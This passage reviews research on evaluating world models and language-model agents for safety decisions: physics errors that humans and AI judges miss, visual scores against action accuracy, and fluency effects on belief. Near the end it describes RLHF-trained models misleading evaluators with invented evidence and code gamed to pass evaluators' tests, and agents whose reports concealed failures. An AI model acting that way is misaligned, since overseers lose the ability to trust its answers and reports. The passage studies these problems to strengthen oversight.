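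Viewers were better at spotting errors involving rapid motion and solid objects that moved or changed shape wrongly. They did worse with light and heat in third-person clips, and with liquids, heat and friction in first-person clips. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) cites research on still images showing that people can miss large inconsistencies in shadows and reflections, which fits the viewers' trouble with light. Their trouble with friction is more worrying for the warehouse, because a wheel that grips a wet floor too well is less striking than a box that melts.

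The AI judges were general-purpose models that can process video, and they tended to call almost everything realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed over 74% of the flawed third-person clips and 90% of the first-person ones. Showing it more frames didn't help. On third-person clips from one generator, its J fell from 13.7% at one frame per second to 8.1% at ten. Giving two other models more time to reason raised J by no more than 2 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced these judges and may do better, but a company screening clips with one of them would have passed most of the flawed clips on to its human reviewers.

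### Physics or picture quality?

In the viewing test, every clip with physical errors was generated and every clip without them was real. A viewer who noticed smeared textures and ignored the physics would also have scored well, so the results may overstate how well people see physical errors.

*PHYPROBE* (2026), which introduces an automated scorer of physical consistency, says that people rating a video's physics generally respond to its overall quality, because bad physics often appears alongside other visual faults. The paper gives this as a reason for building the scorer and does not test it on annotators, but some of its results are consistent with it. The scorer was trained on 371,000 pairs of videos chosen to indicate physical consistency, with no labels for general preference. On one benchmark, it still predicted which videos people preferred about as well as the better of two systems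 built for that purpose (72.7% against 68.2% when ties counted, and 71.0% against 72.2% when they did not). On another benchmark, it did worse than the other system, at 65.3% against 73.6%.

Physical errors and ugly pictures may occur together, in which case a good physics scorer would predict preferences too. Or the physics labels may partly record how much the annotators liked the picture. The results fit both explanations. The scorer also ranked 98% or more of pairs correctly when one video was real, but only 66–75% when both were generated. Real videos probably have better physics, but they also differ from generated ones in many ways unrelated to physics.

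If annotators do respond to overall quality, a reviewer would rate a blurry clip with sound physics too low and a sharp clip with bad physics too high. Testing this requires videos that differ in physics but have the same quality, scene, prompt and generator. According to *PHYPROBE*, no known benchmark with reliable human ratings provides this. O'Sullivan and colleagues came close by changing only the motion, but their scene was two grey balls, so their results don't show whether attractive visuals make up for a physically wrong collision.

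### Properties that cannot be seen

Looking more closely would not help reviewers when nothing in the motion itself is visibly wrong. O'Sullivan and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated ball that struck an L-shaped block and made it spin. Most distorted collisions between two balls were impossible whatever the balls weighed, but a spin that was too fast for the block would have been correct for one made of a lighter material. Viewers had to remember that the ball and the block were equally dense, and they complained more about this task than about any other.

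Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, tested four video generators on such hidden properties, specifically viscosity, surface condition, elasticity and mass. They gave each generator a frame from a real robot video and a description that stated a property the frame did not show, such as that the tea in an ordinary pot was as thick as molasses or that a tape dispenser was extremely heavy. Annotators gave each clip two ratings from 1 to 4, one for physical plausibility and one for whether the outcome reflected the stated property. The table counts a rating of 3 or 4 as a yes.

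| | Reflected the property | Did not reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked plausible | 13 | 34 |
| Looked implausible | 15 | 57 |

Of the 47 plausible clips, 34 (72%) did not reflect the property. All four generators showed the molasses-like tea pouring like ordinary tea, and all four clips looked plausible. In another clip, the heavy tape dispenser stayed put when the robot pushed it, but the robot's hand passed through it. A reviewer would reject that clip and accept the tea clips, although only the tape dispenser behaved as its stated weight required.

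The 72% depends heavily on one generator, MAGI, which produced 21 of the 34 clips, often because its robot hardly moved. A robot that never tips the teapot breaks no laws of physics, but it doesn't show how thick the tea is either, and the rating scale could not separate this missing evidence from a visible contradiction. Without MAGI, half of the plausible clips reflected the property, compared with fewer than a quarter of the implausible ones, so plausibility was some guide to the hidden property in the other three generators, though a poor one. Each clip also had only one rating, from a member of the research team.

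Milkey and colleagues also tested ten AI judges. Many performed near chance when asked whether a clip was physically plausible. Eight of the ten did better when asked about specific errors, such as objects that vanish or pass through each other. With these questions, the best judge gave a more plausible clip the higher score about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same model scored only 57% when it judged whether a clip reflected the hidden property, even though the question stated the property and the expected outcome. A reviewer of warehouse rollouts would not usually have that information. Comparing a clip with a recording of the real event, as the Physics-IQ benchmark does, avoids judging by eye, but someone must have filmed the event.

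Several of the quantities that decide whether a robot is safe are hidden in this way. Take friction and delay. If a robot brakes as hard as its grip on the floor allows, its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

A robot's stopping distance depends on its speed, the delay before it brakes and the friction between it and the floor. At 2 metres per second with no delay, the robot stops in 34 cm on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. On a dustier floor with a coefficient of 0.3, and with a delay of 60 milliseconds, it needs 80 cm. Both stops would look smooth on video. A reviewer could measure the distance in the clip but could not tell whether it was right for the real warehouse floor.

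Mass and force are even harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that viewers can only infer force and energy from what they see. Suppose a 50 kg robot bumps into a shelf at half a metre per second and comes to rest. If the contact lasts 40 milliseconds, the average force is 625 newtons, and if it lasts 10 milliseconds, the force is 2,500 newtons. The clips in *PhysicsLENS* ran at 24 frames per second, with about 42 milliseconds between frames, so either bump could begin and end between two frames. Doubling the robot's mass would double both forces, but the video would look the same.

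An engineer can at least look up the friction coefficient in a hand-built simulator and compare it with a measurement of the real floor, but a world model that generates video usually has no such number.

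## Whether visual quality predicts real-world results

A reviewer who has no friction coefficient to check may judge a world model by how good its videos look. This is a bias only if better-looking environments don't also give more accurate success rates. Researchers have tested this link for robots and for driving, and their results differ partly because "visual quality" can mean two things. It can mean that a video is sharp, well lit and generally like real footage, or that it matches what a camera would have recorded after the same actions.

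### Measuring looks and results

In a closed-loop rollout, the warehouse robot's policy receives a frame and chooses a movement, the world model generates a short video segment of the predicted result, and the policy chooses its next movement from that segment. The runs in *GigaWorld-1* each joined 20 to 30 of these segments. Each segment starts from the one before, so errors build up, and a shelf that drifts a few centimetres per segment may be blocking the aisle by the end.

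The standard score for looking good is Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD. Researchers pass a set of real clips and a set of generated clips through a video-recognition network, which turns each clip into a list of numbers. They then summarise each set by its mean (μ) and its covariance (Σ), which describes how the numbers vary together. With 1 for the real set and 2 for the generated set:

FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

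The first term compares the average clips, and the second compares how the clips vary (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). The score is zero when the two summaries are identical.

The FVD formula does not pair each generated clip with the action that produced it. Suppose a driving model shows a left turn whenever the policy commands a right turn, and vice versa. If the test contains equal numbers of left and right turns, the clips will be as varied and lifelike as those from a model that gets the directions correct. The two models will have nearly the same FVD, even though the first can't be used to judge how the policy handles turns.

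The usual measure of predictive validity, the correlation between real and simulated success rates, is Pearson's:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ is its rate in the environment, x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and Σ now means a sum over policies. The correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they show no linear trend. With few policies, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, its absolute value must exceed about 0.71 with eight policies and 0.95 with four.

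Some studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly an environment misorders policies and is zero for a perfect ranking. For each policy, researchers look at the other policies that the environment misorders relative to it and take the largest difference in real-world performance. They then average these differences across all policies. If there are only two policies, with real success rates of 80% and 60%, and the environment ranks them in the wrong order, the violation is 0.20.

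### Realistic videos of impossible events

The best-known evidence against a link between realism and accuracy comes from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. They gave video generators the start of each event and had them produce the next five seconds. They then compared the generated video with the real recording, measuring how well it matched where, when and how much movement occurred, and how closely the pixels matched. They combined these measures into a score, Physics-IQ, on which a second real take of the same event would get 100.

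The best of eight generators, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora made the most realistic videos but scored lowest, at 10.0. To measure realism, the researchers showed an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pairs of videos of the same event, one real and one generated, and asked it to pick the generated one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora and 86.9% of the time for a version of another generator, Lumiere.

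Across the eight generators, realism and Physics-IQ had a correlation of −0.46, so the more realistic ones tended to do worse on physics. But the p-value was .249, so if the two were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least this strong about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.88 to 0.36, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Eight generators are therefore too few to establish the claim in the paper's abstract that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism".

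Sora also accounts for most of the negative slope. Its low score reflects both its physics and its frequent cuts to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which the score penalised heavily. Motamed and colleagues expected a version that followed those instructions to do much better. They also found that Gemini's explanations for its choices often had little to do with what was in the videos, which makes Gemini a doubtful judge of realism.

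Some individual videos are more persuasive than the correlation. In one scene, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. The video generator Runway Gen 3 continued the scene by having the match light a candle that appeared from nowhere. Every frame was sharp and realistic, but the sequence was impossible. This example shows that a realistic video can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

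A later audit of the physics score, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), found that some prompts described the event wrongly or left out facts needed to predict it, and that some recordings contained unrelated movement. The researchers corrected more than half of the samples and rewrote the prompts to suit each generator. When they scored six newer generators under the old and new methods, four of the 15 pairs changed order. The better prompts helped Sora 2 most, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement.

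The original score therefore partly measured how well a generator handled vague prompts. Random errors like this usually pull a correlation towards zero, so the 2025 study could have missed a real link between realism and physics. Physics-IQ also tests whether a generator can continue a scene correctly with no agent involved, which is only part of what a reviewer needs from a world model.

### Attractive predictions and useful ones

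Another way to test whether good-looking predictions are useful is to have an agent plan with them. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an agent proposed several plans, a world model generated a video of what each would lead to, and the agent carried out the plan with the best predicted result. It then observed its new surroundings and planned again. In one task, the agent moved around a simulated building to identify an object that was partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. Without a world model, the agent succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes. The table gives its success rate with four video generators, before and after further training on examples of actions and their visible results.

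| Video generator | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| SVD | 57.7% | 61.0% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 62.6% |
| Wan2.2 (large version) | 59.5% | 62.4% |

SVD has about a tenth as many parameters as Wan2.1, but after further training it was more useful to the agent than Wan2.1 was without that training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that control matters more than visual quality, because a generator that responds reliably to actions lets the agent compare plans properly. They measured visual quality with two automated predictors of which images people like, and control by how similar each predicted frame looked to the frame the agent would actually have seen. Since both measures are based on images, their finding is that the visual accuracy of predicted frames helps an agent more than their visual appeal.

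Runway Gen4 was an exception to this finding. This commercial generator took only text prompts and had no further training on actions, yet it had the highest success rate in the task, 64.8%. Something about a strong general-purpose generator evidently helped, perhaps partly its visual quality.

World models helped less when the agent had to control a robot arm. An agent that succeeded in 44.5% of 200 episodes without a world model succeeded in 44.0% to 46.5% with one, a gain of at most four episodes. A weaker controller improved more, from 24.0% to 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues think contact between the gripper and objects is harder to predict than the change in view as an agent moves through a building. These results all come from simulators, so they don't show how the agents would perform in the real world.

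In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored video from each of 14 world models by averaging 16 automated measures. Across models, this score had a correlation of 0.825 with the ratings of 70 human annotators. The correlation was 0.600 with how well a robot policy learned from the generated videos, and only 0.360 with how often a robot succeeded when it used the world model to plan.

The drop in correlation from 0.825 to 0.360 fits the idea that people and robots need different things from a video, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The planning test covered only six models and two tasks, and with six data points, a correlation of 0.360 is compatible with almost any true value. The combined score also includes measures of physics, geometry and instruction following, so it does not isolate visual quality. The test again measured success in a simulator.

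The annotators gave their highest ratings for both overall quality and obeying physics to two commercial generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6. On a separate measure of how closely the robot arm followed its recorded path, these two scored 0.12, while Ctrl-World, a robot world model with much blurrier frames, scored 0.48. Ctrl-World had the advantage of receiving the robot's actions, whereas the commercial generators received only a written instruction. An arm can also take a different route without breaking any laws of physics, so the annotators were not necessarily wrong. But a safety reviewer needs to see the route this robot would take, and a clip of a different competent route could earn the same high rating.

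The driving comparison by Oefinger and colleagues, from the first section, measures this problem more directly. They obtained 400 clips from each of two world models, Vista and Epona, and used a recognition model to work out each generated car's path.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Variant of FVD more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
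| Clips that showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest rollout with an average error of 1.8 m or less | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

The 1.8 metres is half the width of a standard American traffic lane, so cars in Vista's videos had strayed by more than half a lane, on average, within about two seconds. Yet Vista's videos were closer to real footage on both visual measures.

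Both models were poor at showing a car starting from rest or coming to a stop. This weakness is more worrying for the warehouse reviewer than the difference between the models, because the reviewer mainly wants to know whether the robot stops in time.

The recognition model was accurate to about 0.8 metres on real clips, so its errors are too small to explain the gap of 2.2 metres. But Vista's clips came from an existing benchmark, while Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's themselves and had to convert the commands into its format. They also compared each video with a command rather than a real drive. A world model could put the car in the right place and still get other drivers' reactions wrong.

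### When poor images spoil the test

As the first section explained, bad images can make a good policy fail if it works from a camera. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that appearance matters for this reason. They filmed six real scenes for a few minutes each and rebuilt them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured discs that software can redraw from any angle. A conventional physics simulator handled movement and contact. The researchers then ran four robot policies in both the rebuilt and the real scenes.

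Performance in the two settings had an average correlation of 0.9 across the six scenes, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. With only four policies, a correlation of 0.81 in one scene isn't convincing by itself, but strong agreement in all six is harder to attribute to chance. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with the policies' results on RoboArena, a separate benchmark that uses real robots.

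At first, the rebuilt scenes did not reliably produce such good predictions. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues had real robots carry out the movements while the policies saw simulated images. This showed that the images caused most of the error. They suspect small differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects, which they say may seem "negligible to human observers". A reviewer could therefore find a simulated scene convincing without noticing that it causes the policy to make mistakes.

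To fix this, they briefly trained the policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes to adapt them to simulated images. Plainer versions of the test scenes, including some without surface textures, then also predicted real-world results fairly well, although Gaussian splatting still gave the best predictions. The drawback for a safety reviewer is that the extra training changes the policy. If the warehouse company tests the adjusted version but installs the original, it will have tested a slightly different policy from the one it uses.

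Jain and colleagues also tried Libero, a popular benchmark with simpler, hand-built scenes. Nearly every policy scored between 90% and 95% on it, although the same policies ranged from poor to good on real robots. This suggests that Libero is a poor predictor of real-world performance, but it doesn't show that its graphics are the reason, because its tasks were different too.

Realistic video did not guarantee good predictions either. When Jain and colleagues ran the policies in the world model Ctrl-World, objects often changed or behaved impossibly as the robot handled them, and the policy rankings were poor, with a mean maximum rank violation of 0.22. In *WorldArena*, Ctrl-World's results for five policies had closely tracked a simulator's, but Shang and colleagues had first trained it on data from that simulator, whereas Jain and colleagues used it in varied real scenes. A good correlation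 in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a world model will predict well in another, even when its videos look much the same.

In long rollouts, poor images can make a test useless. *GigaWorld-1* reports FVD for successive parts of 40-second rollouts. For SVD, it rose from 174 in the first eight seconds to 444 in the last eight, as the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Such frames no longer show a recognizable warehouse, so a policy's failures on them are not evidence of how it would behave in one. For a version of Wan 2.1 with a memory of earlier frames, FVD rose only from 35 to 98.

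For this reason, Oefinger and colleagues make basic visual quality the entry requirement in their "admissibility ladder", a series of checks described in a later section. Once a world model meets that requirement, a higher score doesn't count further in its favor. On this view, visual quality can rule an environment out but cannot show that its results are accurate. That would explain why bad images spoil tests, while the better-looking of two decent models may be the worse one to test in.

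### A human score that includes looks

In the main analysis of *GigaWorld-1*, visual fidelity was the best predictor of how highly people scored a world model, with a correlation of 0.78, followed by geometry at 0.71, although the abstract says that a world model's value for testing depends on "long-horizon, action-faithful rollout consistency rather than short-term visual realism".

The data came from a public challenge with over 100 teams. The researchers sampled 324,000 generated segments, but human annotators scored complete runs of 20 to 30 segments each, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs. The correlations were calculated across challenge entries, so their precision depends on the number of entries, not the number of segments.

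Annotators compared each run with a recording of the real robot and gave it a score from 0 to 3. A run with the correct outcome and high fidelity got 3, and one with the correct outcome and low fidelity got 2. A run with the wrong outcome got 1 if it had high fidelity and 0 if it did not. Let C be the share of a model's runs with the correct outcome and F the share with high fidelity. The model's average score is then:

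score = 2C + F

A world model that always predicts the right outcome but always looks poor would score 2.0. It would rank below a model that always looks good but is right only 55% of the time, which would score 2.1, even though the first model would be the better choice for testing the warehouse robot.

Part of the 0.78 correlation is therefore built in, because the researchers correlated measures of visual fidelity with a score that already included fidelity. The result isn't entirely circular, because a score of 3 also required the robot and objects to move as they did in the recording. Correlating the visual measures with C alone would show how much of the link remains.

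It also matters which visual measure a reviewer relies on. Subject consistency, which checks whether objects keep the same appearance throughout a clip, had a correlation of 0.88 with the human score. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45, and a measure of texture stability had one of −0.42. A model can do well on the last two measures by producing a still image, which does not respond to anything the policy does.

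GigaWorld-1, the model the researchers built from these findings, fits the abstract better than the 0.78 does. Its larger version had less sharp frames than a rival, Cosmos-Predict2.5 (0.677 against 0.718 on image quality), but its robot arm followed the recorded path about twice as well (0.356 against 0.177). The paper describes a 14.9% improvement over strong baselines on its "core evaluator-alignment metric", but that metric averages six video measures, including image quality and aesthetic appeal, and doesn't measure agreement with real success rates.

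A separate test compared predicted success rates with a real robot's results on four tasks, with an AI judge helping to score the runs. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the robot's results than three models from the challenge, which often predicted success where the robot had failed. The paper attributes these errors to generated videos that look plausible but do not show poor actions failing.

### Correct rankings with the wrong success rates

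A photorealistic world model can also make policies look worse than they are. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot data so that it would respond to a robot's movements. They ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in this world model and in the real world, with more than 1,600 real trials. People watched each eight-second generated run and marked it as a success or a failure. In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

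The team then tested unfamiliar scenes by using an image editor to add a coloured cloth as a new background, a soft toy nearby or a new object to pick up. They edited the first frame, generated the rest of the video, and rebuilt each scene in the real world for comparison. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the new background more, and the new object most. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86, but it was based on only a handful of conditions, and the predicted rates were again too low. Predictions were less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all the policies did badly with them.

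The team also learned from the videos why the best policy failed with new objects, which a success rate alone would not have shown. The robot often reached for a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

Other world models err in the opposite direction, overestimating success. In *WorldArena*, both world models used to test policies gave higher success rates than the simulator did, including Ctrl-World, which had the strong correlation. *ProWorld* (2026) shows how large this error can be even when the correlation is high. On the best-fit line for its results, a policy with a real success rate of 20% appears to succeed about 34% of the time. When the world model is also trained on failures, that figure drops to about 27%, which halves the error.

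An error of this size could change whether a robot is approved. Suppose the warehouse company requires a robot to recover without help from at least 30% of dropped boxes. A robot that recovers from 20% in the real warehouse would pass in the first version of the world model and fail in the second.

The company could use the fitted line to correct the rates, but it would need real trials to find the line. Assuming that the videos overstated performance and subtracting a few points would have made the error larger in the Veo tests. The line also describes the average policy, so an individual robot's results may fall some way above or below it.

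### Looking for hazards in generated scenes

The Gemini Robotics team also used Veo to look for unsafe behaviour that would be dangerous to stage. They generated tabletop scenes containing a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a hot object, and paired each with an ambiguous request. A robot might have to "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle, or put something on a counter where some places were too close to a person. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen the scenes so that neither the picture nor the request alone showed what was safe, because they wanted cases where they had to run the policy to find out what it would do.

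Researchers found potentially unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced examples of it on a real robot. Once the real robot has done something unsafe, the accuracy of the video that prompted the test no longer matters. A world model is therefore useful for finding hazards even if the success rates it predicts are wrong.

A set of generated runs with no hazards is much weaker evidence. The correlations in this study are based on whether robots moved objects to the right place, so they do not show how often the world model would miss a dangerous movement. Robot training data probably contains very few injuries. If the warehouse reviewer watches a hundred photorealistic clips in which the robot never touches a worker, the reason may be that the robot is safe or that the world model cannot generate a collision.

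## How fluent text makes reports and test settings persuasive

Suppose the warehouse company also wants a language model agent to handle returns by chatting with customers, looking up their orders and issuing refunds. The reviewer reads transcripts of test conversations and a report summarizing them. A language model may have written all of this, including the customers' messages, the order records and the report. Nearly all of it will read well, whether or not the agent refunded the right amounts.

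### From easy reading to belief

A sentence can be easy to read because it fits what the reader already knows, or because the type is clear and the writer skilled. Readers notice the ease more readily than its cause. According to Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Experiences as Information*, easy reading feels mildly pleasant, and readers explain that feeling in terms of the question they are trying to answer. They attribute the ease to memory when deciding whether they have seen the sentence before, and to truth when deciding whether it is true.

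This inference is often sensible, because a report is harder to read when it contradicts itself or what the reader knows. Schwarz and colleagues therefore call ease a "valid but fallible" sign. They list five things people consider when they judge a claim: whether it fits their other beliefs, whether it is coherent, who made it, who else accepts it and how much evidence supports it. People can check each of these with effort or rely on how easy the claim feels to process. A reviewer who reads "the agent confirmed the customer's identity before every refund" can search the transcripts for the confirmations, or can move on because the sentence sounds right.

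In the best-known experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) made text easier or harder to read by changing only its colour. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

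The effect was small, with a standardised size (d) of about 0.13, meaning the average response to the clear statements was higher than roughly 55% of responses to the faint ones. Repeating a statement has a stronger effect, with a d of 0.49 in a meta-analysis. According to a 2009 review by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer, which Schwarz and colleagues cite, different sources of ease have similar effects on judgment. Typeface is therefore probably a minor worry for a safety reviewer, but repeating a claim in a report's summary, body and conclusion may make it more persuasive than the evidence warrants.

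Schwarz and colleagues describe experiments in which repetition made people more likely to accept that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, even if they knew that the Pacific is larger. Warning people in advance that some claims will be false weakens this effect, but warning them afterwards makes no noticeable difference. A photograph that proves nothing can also make a claim more believable if it helps the reader imagine what the claim describes. A screenshot of a refund page might do the same for a claim about refunds.

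The effect of ease is also stronger when a person meets both easy and difficult material than when everything is equally easy. If language models write every report a reviewer reads, the reports' smoothness may come to have little influence. It would have more influence if the reviewer read a polished report from the agent's developer alongside a tester's clumsy notes about a wrong refund.

People rely less on how easy a text is to read when they care about accuracy and have time to think, and more when they are busy or in a hurry. Most of the experiments used trivia or advertising claims with little at stake, so a conscientious reviewer with enough time may be less influenced by fluent text than the participants were.

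### Hard-to-read type

If people are too trusting of text that is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues seemed to show this in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and students had to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. Students who read the problems in a faint, awkward font solved 2.45 on average, while those who read them in a normal font solved 1.90. The researchers proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

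Later experiments did not reproduce the result, though it appeared in at least three bestselling books. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick et al., 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for 7,367 participants in total. Participants solved an average of 1.43 problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the awkward one. The 95% confidence interval for the awkward font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, which rules out any benefit large enough to be useful. Only the original experiment found a significant improvement.

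Meyer and colleagues also found that the original result depended entirely on the widget problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the awkward font and 4 of 20 in the normal one. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group had done unusually badly. The pooled data also gave no sign that the awkward font helped cleverer people, although defenders of the original result had suggested it did. *Disfluent Fonts Do Not Help People to Solve Math and Non-Math Problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) later found no benefit either, whatever people's skill with numbers.

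The awkward font did slow people down, from about 50 seconds to 53 in the four experiments that timed them. It may also help memory, since several research groups have found that people remember more of what they read in a difficult font. But reading more slowly is not the same as checking what you read. Schwarz and colleagues still maintain that difficulty can prompt closer analysis, and cite an experiment on trick questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Meyer and Frederick could not replicate the font effect on the Moses question.

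These failures don't undermine the finding that easy-to-read statements seem truer, because the claim that difficulty improves reasoning also requires difficulty to make readers more careful. A reader can find an ugly report less believable without examining it any more closely. Printing the agent's reports in grey italics would probably annoy the reviewer without helping them catch the wrong refunds.

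### Answers trained to win approval

Clear type happens to make a statement easier to accept, but training can systematically make a language model's errors easier to accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. An answer can earn a high score by being right or by seeming right to someone who hasn't checked it thoroughly.

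*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people approve wrong answers more often after a model has had such training. The two tasks had known correct answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned bonuses for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

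For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of feedback: people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares replies from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a predictor, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

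| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Mistaken judgments before training | Mistaken judgments after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

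The figures for wrong answers cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are for the same problems. Training barely improved the share of correct answers, yet overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the first source of feedback, evaluators were mistaken 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. Overall approval rose by only 6 points in that case, so evaluators probably also approved fewer correct answers. In the terms of the first section, they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more lenient towards wrong answers.

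Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds against 540). But the reading task's 3,700 words would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument, much as a reviewer with a thick file of transcripts relies on the summary at the front.

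The model's arguments fit the theory of fluency quite well. Before training, the model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its made-up statistics persuaded one evaluator.

Fluency does not explain why people approved more of the faulty programs after training, because training made those programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on simple tests, which the training had taught the model to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Bad answers can therefore win approval without being easy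 to read, so distrusting smooth prose would not protect a reviewer against opaque code.

When Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers, those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was evidently the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general. One detection technique had caught deliberately planted misbehaviour in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at detecting the misleading errors that the flawed reward produced.

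Both base models had about seven billion parameters and are primitive by current standards. Only ten people judged the programs, and the increase in their mistakes was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment shows that ordinary training can make errors more persuasive, but not how often this happens with current models, which developers also train in other ways, or with evaluators who have a whole day.

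### Length without information

A longer explanation can raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people in the United States estimate the probability that a model's answers were correct. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers, but not the probability the model assigned to each answer.

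The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a random correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations mostly failed to convey it.

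A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in the nine-word replies. But they told correct answers from incorrect ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with the nine-word replies (0.57). This almost exactly fits the first section's definition of bias, a shift in the threshold with no gain in sensitivity.

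Ease of reading can't be the whole explanation, since nine words are easier to read than 115. More likely, people treat a longer explanation as more evidence. Participants also had little other information to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A reviewer who knows the company's refund policy is better able to notice when a long, tidy explanation supports the wrong refund.

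Wording that admits doubt seems to help. When the model wrote that it was not sure, people's confidence fell sharply. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. This only estimates the effect of matched explanations, because the researchers did not test them in a new experiment. Using such explanations would also require a developer who wants the report to sound unsure.

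### Agents' accounts of their own work

A report by the returns agent on its own tests would be a long explanation of this kind, and such agents have usually been trained in ways that reward approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also cite work on agents whose reports concealed failures.

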